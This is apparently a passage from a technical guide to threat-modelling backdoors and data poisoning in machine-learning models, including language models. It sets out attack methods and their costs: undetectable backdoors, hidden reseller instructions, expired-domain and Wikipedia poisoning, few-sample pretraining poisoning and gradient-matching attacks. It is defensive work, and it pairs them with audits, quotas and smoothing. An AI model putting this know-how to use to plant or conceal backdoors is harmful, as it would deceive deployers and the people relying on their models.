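Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of gᵢ and x. The trainer is supposed to draw each gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and then learn the wᵢ from data. A dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the correct data but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is always very close to a half-integer (such as 0.5 or 3.5) for a secret vector k. Adding k to the input triggers the backdoor by shifting every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For instance, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.809 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.809. The sum therefore changes sign too, and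 the model gives the opposite answer.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe this construction differently in the MIT lecture notes of April 2026. They put ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ close to a whole number, which shifts each cosine by a full turn and leaves it unchanged. The model then gives the same answer to two inputs that may be far apart, which they call a semantic collision. The arithmetic is right, but the result doesn't meet the notes' definition of a backdoor, which requires the altered input to change the model's answer. In the 2022 paper, the construction reverses the sign of every feature. A threat model that cites this result should therefore list changed answers, not collisions, as the danger.

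The proof of undetectability assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. Cryptographers already base encryption schemes on such problems. Under this assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered gᵢ from honest ones, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of another common type, under a different hardness assumption.

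The theorem applies to a method that never trains the gᵢ, whereas most neural networks start from random weights and then adjust all of them by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They don't prove white-box undetectability for deep image classifiers or language models. This backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who obtains an input both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover k.

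### The construction in working code

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the second construction with ordinary Python libraries. Their implementation uses the half-integer shift and reverses answers as the original paper describes. With inputs of 64 numbers and 1,200 cosine features, the backdoored model was 68.8 per cent accurate on clean inputs, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean model. Adding the secret key changed 86.9 per cent of the backdoored model's answers.

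They traced the remaining failures to a loose setting that let the products ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ fall up to 0.1 from a half-integer. After they tightened this to 0.001, the key changed at least 99.8 per cent of answers. Six statistical tests on the weights and outputs found no significant difference between backdoored and clean models.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence that nobody could detect it. Collins and colleagues tried to show that their tests were sensitive enough by comparing two clean models, and again found no difference, but that comparison checks for false alarms. Checking sensitivity requires a model with a known flaw that the tests ought to catch. They also acknowledge that they chose their sizes for convenience, with inputs of at most 128 numbers, and that nobody has shown the lattice problem to be hard at those sizes.

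The paper also reports that a random fake key changed about 49 per cent of the answers, which it describes as chance level. If the fake keys were about as large as the real one, arbitrary changes of that size already disrupt this model's answers, and the secret key's advantage is that it works almost every time. An attacker who needs one wrong answer and can retry might not need the key at all.

Repeated use of the trigger could also expose the attacker. Every triggered input contains the same offset, so Collins and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that input logs might reveal a pattern even if the model does not.

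### Altering inputs before the model sees them

A customer who can't find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. For the signature construction, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest the simplest method, which is to destroy the signature by writing zeros or random values over the part of each input that could hold it. In their version the signature sits in the last few positions, but a dishonest trainer can put it elsewhere. A simpler backdoor in the 2022 paper, which uses a checksum instead of a signature, reads positions across the entire input. A customer who doesn't know which positions the backdoor uses would have to overwrite a lot of useful data.

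Smoothing requires less knowledge of the attack. The customer adds random noise to several copies of an input, runs each copy through the model and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this protects against any backdoor triggered by changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise, no matter how the trainer built the model. Their proof that the smoothed model stays accurate applies only if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input, but the customer can also measure accuracy directly.

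Smoothing suits hosted models in that it needs only queries. The courier could send ten noisy copies of each photograph and average the confidence scores, at ten times the price. But the customer has to choose the noise level, and more noise means more errors on honest inputs. A trainer who can guess the level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, or protect the signature with an error-correcting code. Collins and colleagues didn't test smoothing. Random changes may already scramble their small model's outputs, so noise strong enough to hide the key could make the model useless.

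Further training is a less reliable remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent can't change, whatever the loss function. A customer might notice this extreme version, because fine-tuning would leave every weight unchanged.

### Auditing the training and the answers

Another approach is verifiable computation, which Goldwasser and colleagues discuss. The trainer supplies a proof that it ran an agreed program, and the customer checks the proof with much less effort than the training took. A trainer that planted the signature backdoor would fail this check, because the agreed program doesn't add a signature checker to the model.

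The random-features backdoor could pass an audit that checks only whether the trainer ran the agreed program, because the trainer does run it and tampers only with its random numbers. The audit must therefore cover the random numbers too. The customer can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. A threat model that relies on an audit should specify where the random numbers come from.

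Proving that the training was run correctly takes considerably more computation than the training alone. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious problem, which is that the trainer may choose the program. Verification suits a customer who knows exactly which program to use and needs only computing power. Many customers also pay for expertise, and a trainer who chooses the program can choose a bad one and then prove that it was run faithfully. The proof wouldn't help with the thieving driver either, since running the training correctly on his photographs produces a backdoor and a valid proof.

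A proof about training covers one set of weights, but the customer of a hosted service never receives the weights and can't tell which ones produced a given answer. The provider could therefore train one model honestly and serve another. To rule this out, an auditor must link each answer, or at least a random sample of answers that the provider can't predict, to the model that passed the training audit. The auditor must also check that the provider hasn't altered the inputs before they reach the model.

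If the customer can't get such an audit, it has to trust the provider or avoid leaving the decision to the model. The courier could have a clerk inspect a random tenth of the parcels that the model classifies as intact. This check doesn't depend on how the trainer planted the backdoor, and it limits how many torn parcels a thief could get through before someone noticed.

### A reseller who never touches the weights

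Some firms sell a customised language model without training anything. They rent a general model from a large provider and write instructions that the service places before every user's message. Suppose the courier buys one to sort claims emails into "pay" and "investigate". The reseller could add a hidden instruction to answer "pay" whenever an email contains a certain unusual phrase. The model would still give sensible answers to ordinary emails, but an accomplice who knew the phrase would get his claims paid.

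To the courier, this behaves like any other backdoor, and a test on ordinary emails would miss it, but the model itself is unchanged. The reseller has none of the kinds of control that NIST lists, over training data, parameters or source code, and needs only an ordinary customer account with the provider. The method resembles prompt injection, except that the dishonest instructions come from the operator, whom the model is supposed to obey.

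The provider could pass every check described so far. Its training may have been honest, and a proof of inference would correctly show that the right model processed the text it received, even though that text included the hidden instruction. An audit would help the courier only if the auditor could see the complete input, including everything the reseller added. The reseller can also remove the instruction before an inspection and restore it afterwards, which is much harder with a backdoor in the weights of a model the customer has already downloaded.

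The courier can probably rent the same underlying model, so it has a remedy that victims of backdoored weights usually lack. It could ask the reseller for the full instructions, run them from its own account, and compare the answers with the reseller's on real emails. If the reseller refuses to disclose the instructions, the threat model should allow for the reseller choosing any answer for any input, even though it can't change the weights.

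## Estimate how much training data an outsider can contribute

Even if the courier firm trusts the company that trains its model, people who can only supply data could still poison the training set. A threat model needs to estimate how many poisoned samples could reach training, what share of the set they would make up, and what they would cost the attacker. Saying only that "the attacker can poison the training data" doesn't distinguish a driver with four doctored photographs from a vendor who supplied half the set.

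### Count, share and cost

An attacker rarely gets everything he submits into the training set. A first estimate of the count is

poisoned samples = accounts × samples per account × fraction kept

and the share follows from it:

share = poisoned samples ÷ (clean samples + poisoned samples)

Suppose a driver's account accepts 50 photographs a day for the 20 working days before training, and the firm keeps 40 per cent of them after discarding blurred and near-identical pictures. The driver then gets 400 photographs into training, or 1 per cent of the firm's 40,000. The threat model should list the risk to his job as well as the price of a roll of stickers.

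Published shares don't all use this denominator. Some papers report the ratio of poisoned to clean data, which *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) converts to a share by dividing the ratio by one plus the ratio. One poisoned sample per hundred clean ones is a ratio of 1 per cent and a share of 0.99 per cent, a negligible difference, but one per four is a ratio of 25 per cent and a share of 20 per cent. For language models, the share also depends on whether a paper counts documents or tokens (words and word fragments).

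Researchers long stated poisoning budgets as percentages of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples matters more, and their evidence is good enough that a threat model should always include that number. How many poisoned samples an outsider can contribute depends on how they get data into the training set.

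### Expired domains and timed edits

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from copying the pictures. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. If a website's domain has lapsed by then, anyone can register it and serve a different picture from the old address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning and works out what it would have cost.

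By buying lapsed domains, an outsider could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each of ten datasets for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 40,800 images at 0.15 cents each. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images.

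To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but returned only an error message. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. They found a single suspicious domain in one dataset, which belonged to a speculator and returned advertisements, and no malicious case in LAION-400M.

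Someone who buys a domain controls the images but not the captions, so they must find domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. The trained model then misclassified a chosen image as intended 60 per cent of the time. A second test, which tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless image, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. These results show that replacing a tiny share of the data can change a model, but neither test used a trigger, so they don't show how many images a backdoor would need.

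Wikipedia editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and in 2022 the snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before the visit would stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverted it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens. The effect on a model depends on how much of its training data comes from the site. Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words for BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a later text collection. The same edits would therefore have made up nearly 5 per cent of BERT's training set and about 0.1 per cent of the Pile.

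After Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which compare a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of each downloaded file with that of the original. The most popular download program now supports these checks. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended visiting articles in random order or waiting long enough for trusted editors to revert bad edits.

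Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without hashes, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.01 per cent of each. LAION-5B's hashes covered the address and caption but not the picture. Two older face datasets did have proper hashes, but nearly all the third-party programs for downloading the datasets ignored the hashes. Exact checking would also have discarded 183 million of LAION-400M's pictures, which had changed measurably between the dataset's release and August 2022, mostly for innocent reasons as far as anyone could tell.

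Hashes offer no protection against text that was malicious when the crawler first collected it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests the effect of inserting posts into public discussions to promote one of two rival entities, again without a trigger. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preference for the promoted entity rose from 55.3 to 73.9 per cent when the posts made up 0.1 per cent of tokens, and to 58.3 per cent when they made up 0.001 per cent. After instruction tuning, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15 per cent in models ten to twenty times larger.

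### Uploads and bought datasets

Outsiders who contribute through user uploads are usually limited by the number of accounts they have and what each account may submit. A customer who uploads an entire dataset to a fine-tuning service has no such limit. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten harmful examples, costing under $0.20, broke GPT-3.5's safety training. That attack removed a safeguard for every input and planted no trigger, but it shows that price won't stop a malicious customer.

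A firm that buys training examples gives the vendor a similar opportunity. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, studied a vendor who supplies part of the data and controls nothing else. The trigger was an emotional tone, such as angry impatience. The poisoning rate was about 1 per cent, or 364 examples in a set of 36,400 instructions and 55 in a small set for sorting questions by type. One person could write 55 examples in an afternoon. The attack success rate was above 98.25 per cent on the main models, which had about 7 billion parameters.

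### Ratings and hired annotators

A provider that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes lets its users contribute training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could exploit this. Because a language model's answers vary, the user can prompt it until it gives an answer they want and then vote for that answer. When the provider next trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to give that answer to other people. Hillel and colleagues used this method to insert invented facts and false financial news into a model, and to make the code it generated less secure.

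Planting a behaviour with a trigger this way may be harder. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The trigger was a prompt about AI, and the target behaviour was an unrequested negative opinion of AI. With 10 per cent of the pairs poisoned, the attack success rate was 30 per cent on a Pythia model and 7 per cent on a Qwen model, although both had learned to favour the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. The paper attributes this to the method rewarding the preferred response only relative to the rejected one. A response can therefore become ten times more likely than the rejected one and still be too rare to appear.

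Ten per cent of all votes is a lot for one outsider to contribute. To estimate a realistic figure, a reviewer needs to know whether the provider trains on raw votes, how many it uses, and whether it limits votes per account. A provider that trains on a small sample of its votes could be more exposed than you would expect from its total number of users.

Hired annotators can contribute many labels without buying anything. If one person labels a twentieth of the courier's 40,000 photographs, that is 2,000 labels, five times the thieving driver's budget. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, in which a malicious annotator flips preference labels to make a model's answers longer. It also describes PoisonBench, a set of tests in which the effect of poisoned preferences was log-linear in their share of the data.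 If that means the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, each doubling adds about the same amount, so the first few samples do the most damage.

An annotator normally can't change the inputs, so to plant a backdoor he would have to use a feature that some inputs already have, such as a particular retailer's logo on the parcels.

| Route | What limits the count | Does the contributor set the label? |
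|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Domains for sale, moderation, the crawler's filters | In text he writes, yes; for captions already in an index, no |
| User uploads | Accounts and the limit on each | Only if uploaders label their own samples |
| User ratings | Accounts, votes per account, votes used in training | Yes, because the vote is the label |
| Hired annotators | Share of the work, second opinions | Yes, but he can't change the inputs |
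| Third-party datasets | Size of the purchase, the buyer's inspection | Usually |

### Why 250 documents may be enough

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text. Earlier experiments on poisoning this stage assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need to supply more poisoned text to keep the same share.

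Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

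The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the text's perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text had noticeably broken down. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a reader would have to choose from when guessing the next one. With 250 poisoned documents the attack succeeded at every model size, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200. With 100 documents it failed. The 13-billion-parameter model was no harder to poison than the smallest, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

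The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model read 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents make up 0.0035 per cent. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of the larger set would have to place 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. That is more than 600 times as many as the experiment required, and could take a publishing operation rather than a personal blog. The finding also makes Grosse and colleagues' survey less reassuring, since an outsider who can't supply 10 per cent of anyone's data may easily supply 250 documents.

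In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, with 0.1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar success rates, whatever the percentage. Packing many poisoned samples into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. An outsider whose samples are scattered at random would rarely have this problem.

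### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Most hosted services fine-tune models and never pretrain them. Souly and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples:

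attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80 per cent success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 and only about 34 in a set of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one shouldn't be used to predict results for much larger sets.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, again with the switch to German. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Ninety samples are 9 per cent of the smallest set and 0.09 per cent of the largest. A rule limiting each contributor to 1 per cent of the data would therefore stop this attack on the smallest set but easily permit it on the largest.

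The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" only while the training settings stay the same. With 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80 per cent success fell from 90 to 20 as the learning rate (the step size) increased. A fine-tuning customer may be able to choose this setting or may have to accept the provider's default.

### Whether the backdoor survives further training

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, and how quickly it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came first, later training on up to 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate to nearly zero. A courier that keeps updating the same model with undoctored photographs might therefore remove the driver's backdoor over time. If it retrains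 from scratch on stored photographs that still include the doctored ones, the model will learn the backdoor again.

Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training with examples that answered German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent, and for Pythia a longer run brought it close to zero. But these examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to contradict.

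In a follow-up study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested pretraining backdoors in a more realistic training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train them as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker-controlled address, which is much more dangerous than producing gibberish. They gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try worked.

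| Trigger and poisoned share | Success, 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| File paths containing a company's name, 0.1% | 92.7% |
| Rare string of symbols, 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, 0.1% (single run) | 20.0% |
| Rare string, 0.01% (single run) | 0.8% |
| Rare string, 0.0005% (single run) | 1.4% |

The smallest share in the table amounts to 2,500 short documents totalling 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more than the 420,000 poisoned tokens that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiments, yet here the attack worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 tries. So 250 documents are not always enough to plant a backdoor. The number required seems to depend heavily on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows, although single runs at the lower shares are not enough to establish exactly how.

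Hu and colleagues kept the amount of text the same for all three models, so they didn't test whether the required count stays constant as datasets grow. They found that success rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent for the file-path trigger. In the propaganda experiments, by contrast, larger models lost more of the planted preference in later training. One possible reason is that ordinary training examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the backdoor, whereas a general preference can show up in many answers.

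Published experiments leave a large gap above 13 billion parameters, where most commercial flagship models probably lie. For these larger models, a cautious threat model would assume that a few hundred documents might be enough to implant a simple behaviour, and wouldn't rely on a large volume of clean data to protect against complex behaviours.

### What wrong labels are worth

A count of poisoned samples means little unless we know whether the attacker also chooses the labels. In 2017, Chen and colleagues proposed an early and much-cited attack that blends a faint pattern into images and gives them the wrong label. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with later attacks, including several in which every label is correct, and lists the smallest poisoned share at which each reached a success rate above 90 per cent. The last column converts these shares to counts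 for a set of 50,000 images.

| Attack | Labels of poisoned samples | Share needed | Images out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended pattern (Chen and colleagues) | Wrong | 7% | 3,500 |
| LabelConsistent | Correct | 0.40% | 200 |
| Narcissus | Correct | 0.05% | 25 |
| Eminence (Feng and colleagues) | Either | 0.01% or less | 5 or fewer |

Kirci and Gursoy explained why correct labels make an attack harder, but in these figures they seem to help the attacker. This is because the attacks use different triggers. Chen and colleagues' pattern requires no knowledge of the model or its data. Narcissus calculates a trigger that already resembles the target class to a neural network, so the attacker needs only a few samples, but also needs examples of that class and a surrogate model to craft the trigger.

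The table also probably overstates how much poisoned data the older attacks need. Feng and colleagues give 7 per cent for BadNets too, yet Alam and colleagues measured a success rate of 100 per cent with one poisoned image per hundred clean ones. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and minimum shares vary with the dataset and training settings. They derive their own attack by relabelling samples that lie between two classes, so readers should check which labels an experiment used before taking their figure of five images as the number a clean-label attack needs.

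A shortage of target-class samples can also limit a clean-label attack. In a set of 50,000 images with ten equal classes, the 25 images used in Narcissus are 0.5 per cent of the target class. In the courier example, the driver can get enough samples because most parcels are intact and he can photograph as many as he likes.

### The trigger and other people's data

A contributor normally puts the trigger in his samples, but it needn't be the exact version that will appear later. In the agent experiments, Hu and colleagues tested file paths that the model had never seen in training, and the success rate was 92.0 per cent, against 92.2 for paths from the poisoned documents. (Some attacks leave the trigger out of the training data altogether, but these rely on gradients to craft the poison.)

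The outsider also doesn't need to know how the developer will format conversations. The same team compared documents that imitate a conversation with documents that describe in ordinary prose how a system responds to the trigger. For the file-path trigger, the imitations worked on 3.2 per cent of prompts and the prose descriptions on 92.7 per cent. Filtering out text that looks like a chat transcript would therefore miss the more effective version.

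Attacks differ most in how much access to other people's data they assume the attacker has. The driver with the stickers doesn't need to know anything about the other drivers' photographs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, mention an attack that needs very few poisoned images but assumes access to at least a quarter of the training set. Someone outside the courier firm could hardly get that much access, but someone attacking a model trained on public reviews might.

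### Measure what a training process withstands

Published poisoning budgets come from other datasets and settings, so a firm would do better to measure its own. Mithridates does this by poisoning copies of the firm's data. It needs access to the data and the training settings but no change to the training program, so it suits cloud customers.

The audit uses a trigger that is very easy to learn, an artificial pattern covering 5 per cent of each input. The engineer trains the model several times with increasing amounts of poisoned data and measures how often the trigger works. The resistance point is the poisoned share at which the backdoor's accuracy is about halfway between its lowest and highest values. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that realistic attacks use smaller triggers and so need more poisoned samples. An attacker who could alter 5 per cent of an input could often fool a model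 without poisoning it.

The second stage searches for training settings that raise the resistance point, such as a different learning rate or some random noise in the labels. It scores each combination by

α × clean accuracy − (1 − α) × backdoor accuracy

where α reflects how much accuracy the engineer will give up. Someone willing to lose 3 points of clean accuracy to remove 100 points of backdoor accuracy would set α to 100 ÷ 103, or about 0.97.

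The paper reports resistance points as shares. Converted to counts, they look like this:

| Training set | Samples | Poisoned samples at the resistance point, before → after | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 21 → 72 | 92.7% → 90.5% |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 162,770 | 50 → 197 | 92.8% → 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 3 → 16 | 89.3% → 86.5% |
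| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,281,167 | 51 → 128 | 57.9% → 54.6% |
| RTE (pairs of sentences) | 2,490 | 10 → 39 | 70.2% → 68.9% |

The original shares differ by a factor of 100 between datasets, but the counts differ by a factor of 17 and don't rise steadily with dataset size. The models and tasks differ too much for this to confirm Souly and colleagues' result, but it is another reason to record counts.

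On CIFAR-10, the new settings also helped against more realistic attacks. A single-pixel trigger needed 294 images instead of 97, and a strengthened version of Narcissus needed 33 instead of 9. Raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered clean accuracy by 14.8 points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered it by 42.4. The settings also lowered accuracy on a class with few examples, because keeping a model from learning small groups of unusual samples also keeps it from learning some legitimate ones.

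The two searches trained 459 models per task. For CIFAR-10, at 8 to 10 minutes per model, this takes 60 to 80 hours on a single graphics processor, which a firm like the courier could afford. Nobody could afford to pretrain a large language model that many times. On a fine-tuning service that charges for each job, a customer might run only the audit, which would take perhaps a dozen jobs.

### Quotas and provenance checks

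Suppose the courier's audit finds a resistance point of 60 photographs. The backdoor already works about half the time at that number, so the firm wants to keep any single driver well below it. With a quota of 15 photographs per driver, four drivers would have to collude to reach 60. The quota has to count all of a driver's photographs in the training set, including those from earlier rounds. If it resets at each quarterly retraining, one driver can reach 60 in a year.

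How well a quota works depends on how hard it is to get another account. The courier's accounts belong to employees, so a driver can't easily create four. On a public website he might create hundreds, and the quota would only slow him down. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest combining quotas with more data from trusted sources. The trusted data helps if it replaces suspect samples. If it is only added to them, the poisoned share falls but the number of poisoned samples stays the same, and Souly and colleagues' evidence suggests that the number matters more.

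Alongside a quota, the firm can keep a provenance record of who supplied each sample and when, with a hash of the file taken on arrival. By checking the hash again before training, the firm could detect whether anyone had since swapped the picture, as in Carlini and colleagues' attack. The hash check wouldn't expose a photograph that the driver doctored before uploading it, but the record would let the firm find all his other uploads once it became suspicious.

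The firm can also have a clerk recheck the labels on a random 5 per cent of uploads. With three mislabelled photographs in the set, the chance that the clerk sees at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent. With 16 it is 56 per cent, and with 60 it is 95 per cent. If the attacker relies on wrong labels, making the model harder to poison also makes him easier to catch, because he has to submit more mislabelled photographs. Rechecking labels would not expose a clean-label attack, because a photograph of an intact parcel with an orange sticker on it would be correctly marked "intact".

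## Decide whether the attacker can compute or submit gradients

A clerk who rechecks that photograph might still notice the sticker. An attacker who can compute gradients may be able to keep the sticker out of the training data. He makes faint changes to photographs of intact parcels and leaves their labels correct, and the trained model still misreads a torn parcel with a sticker on it.

"Gradient access" can mean two things. An attacker may be able to compute the hosted model's parameter gradients for a loss he chooses, but to use them he still needs a way to change the model, usually poisoned samples. Or he may be able to submit gradients or weight updates that the service applies, which changes the model directly.

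Many people can compute gradients but not submit them, such as anyone who has downloaded a service's public base model. In their index of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues list model poisoning, which covers malicious updates, separately from data poisoning.

### How gradient matching works

An attacker who controlled the labels could insert pictures of torn parcels with stickers, marked "intact". Training on them would lower his loss, which means the model would more often make the mistake he wants. Gradient matching imitates the effect of those pictures using correctly labelled ones. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, made it work against large image classifiers trained from scratch.

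Let g_a be the gradient of the attacker's loss, and g_p the sum of the gradients of the poisoned samples with their correct labels. Both are parameter gradients. The attacker alters the pixels of the poisoned samples to minimise

B = 1 − (g_a · g_p) ÷ (‖g_a‖ × ‖g_p‖)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

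Suppose a model has two weights, g_a is (3, 4), and an ordinary photograph of an intact parcel has the gradient (4, −3). The dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so B is 1, and training on this photograph neither helps nor hinders the attacker. The attacker then alters the pixels until the gradient is (2, 1.5). The dot product is now 12 and the gradients' lengths are 5 and 2.5, so B = 1 − 12 ÷ (5 × 2.5) = 0.04. A training step of size 0.01 on the altered photograph lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.01 × 12 = 0.12.

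Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because gradient lengths vary too much during training to match throughout. They prove that the attacker's loss falls at every training step if the two gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. The attacker can't guarantee that alignment, because he minimises B for one set of weights and the victim's model passes through many others during training. In their test on ResNet-18, a standard image network, the alignment still stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data.

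To find out how a pixel affects B, the attacker has to differentiate the parameter gradient with respect to that pixel. This requires the full weights of some model, though not necessarily the victim's.

In *Witches' Brew*, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image, such as a photograph of his own suitcase. This is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor because there is no trigger. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) turns the method into a backdoor attack. The attacker averages the loss over many images from one class, each with a small colourful patch added and the attacker's chosen label. The patch appears in this calculation and later in the live inputs, but never in the training data. The poisoned training images look almost identical to the originals because no colour value changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

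### What the attacker loses with a surrogate

Souri and colleagues tested how well the backdoor transfers from a surrogate model to a victim model of a different design. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. The table shows the attack success rate for three victim designs.

| Surrogate used to craft the poison | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of the victim's design | 85.3% | 72.9% | 75.2% |
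| One ResNet-18 | – | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Two MobileNet-V2s and two ResNet-34s | 70.3% | – | 46.5% |
| Four models, none of the victim's design | 63.1% | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Six models, some of the victim's design | 68.5% | 67.3% | 85.4% |

Crafting the poison on a single ResNet-18 cost the attacker more than half of his success against the other two designs. Using several surrogates recovered much of it, so keeping the model's design secret is only a modest defence. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the groups of surrogates. Souri and colleagues retrained the single surrogates on the poisoned data four times during crafting but didn't retrain the groups.)

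An attacker also has to anticipate the victim's training routine. Many developers randomly shift, crop and flip images during training. Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded every time when the victim did none of this. When the victim did, it succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time, or 91.25 per cent if the attacker had simulated the same changes while crafting the poison. These changes are so common that an attacker could guess them without inside knowledge.

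The attacker in these experiments had the victim's training data, which a driver would not have. Souri and colleagues trained their surrogates on the same dataset as the victim and then poisoned the images with the largest gradients. Picking images at random instead lowered the success rate on ResNet-18 from 85.3 to 59.4 per cent. A driver could only choose among his own photographs and would have to train his surrogate on whatever similar pictures he could collect, so his backdoor would probably work less often than those in the table.

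The attack also succeeded less often when fewer images were poisoned or the changes to them were smaller. The success rate was 49.8 per cent with 100 poisoned images instead of 500, and 24.7 per cent with 50. With 500 images, halving the permitted change to each colour value lowered the rate to 37.3 per cent. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05 per cent of the images (about 640) gave success rates of 44 and 41 per cent on two model designs and lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 and 3.3 points. An owner with an earlier clean model for comparison might notice that drop. Souri and colleagues warn that results vary widely with the pair of classes involved.

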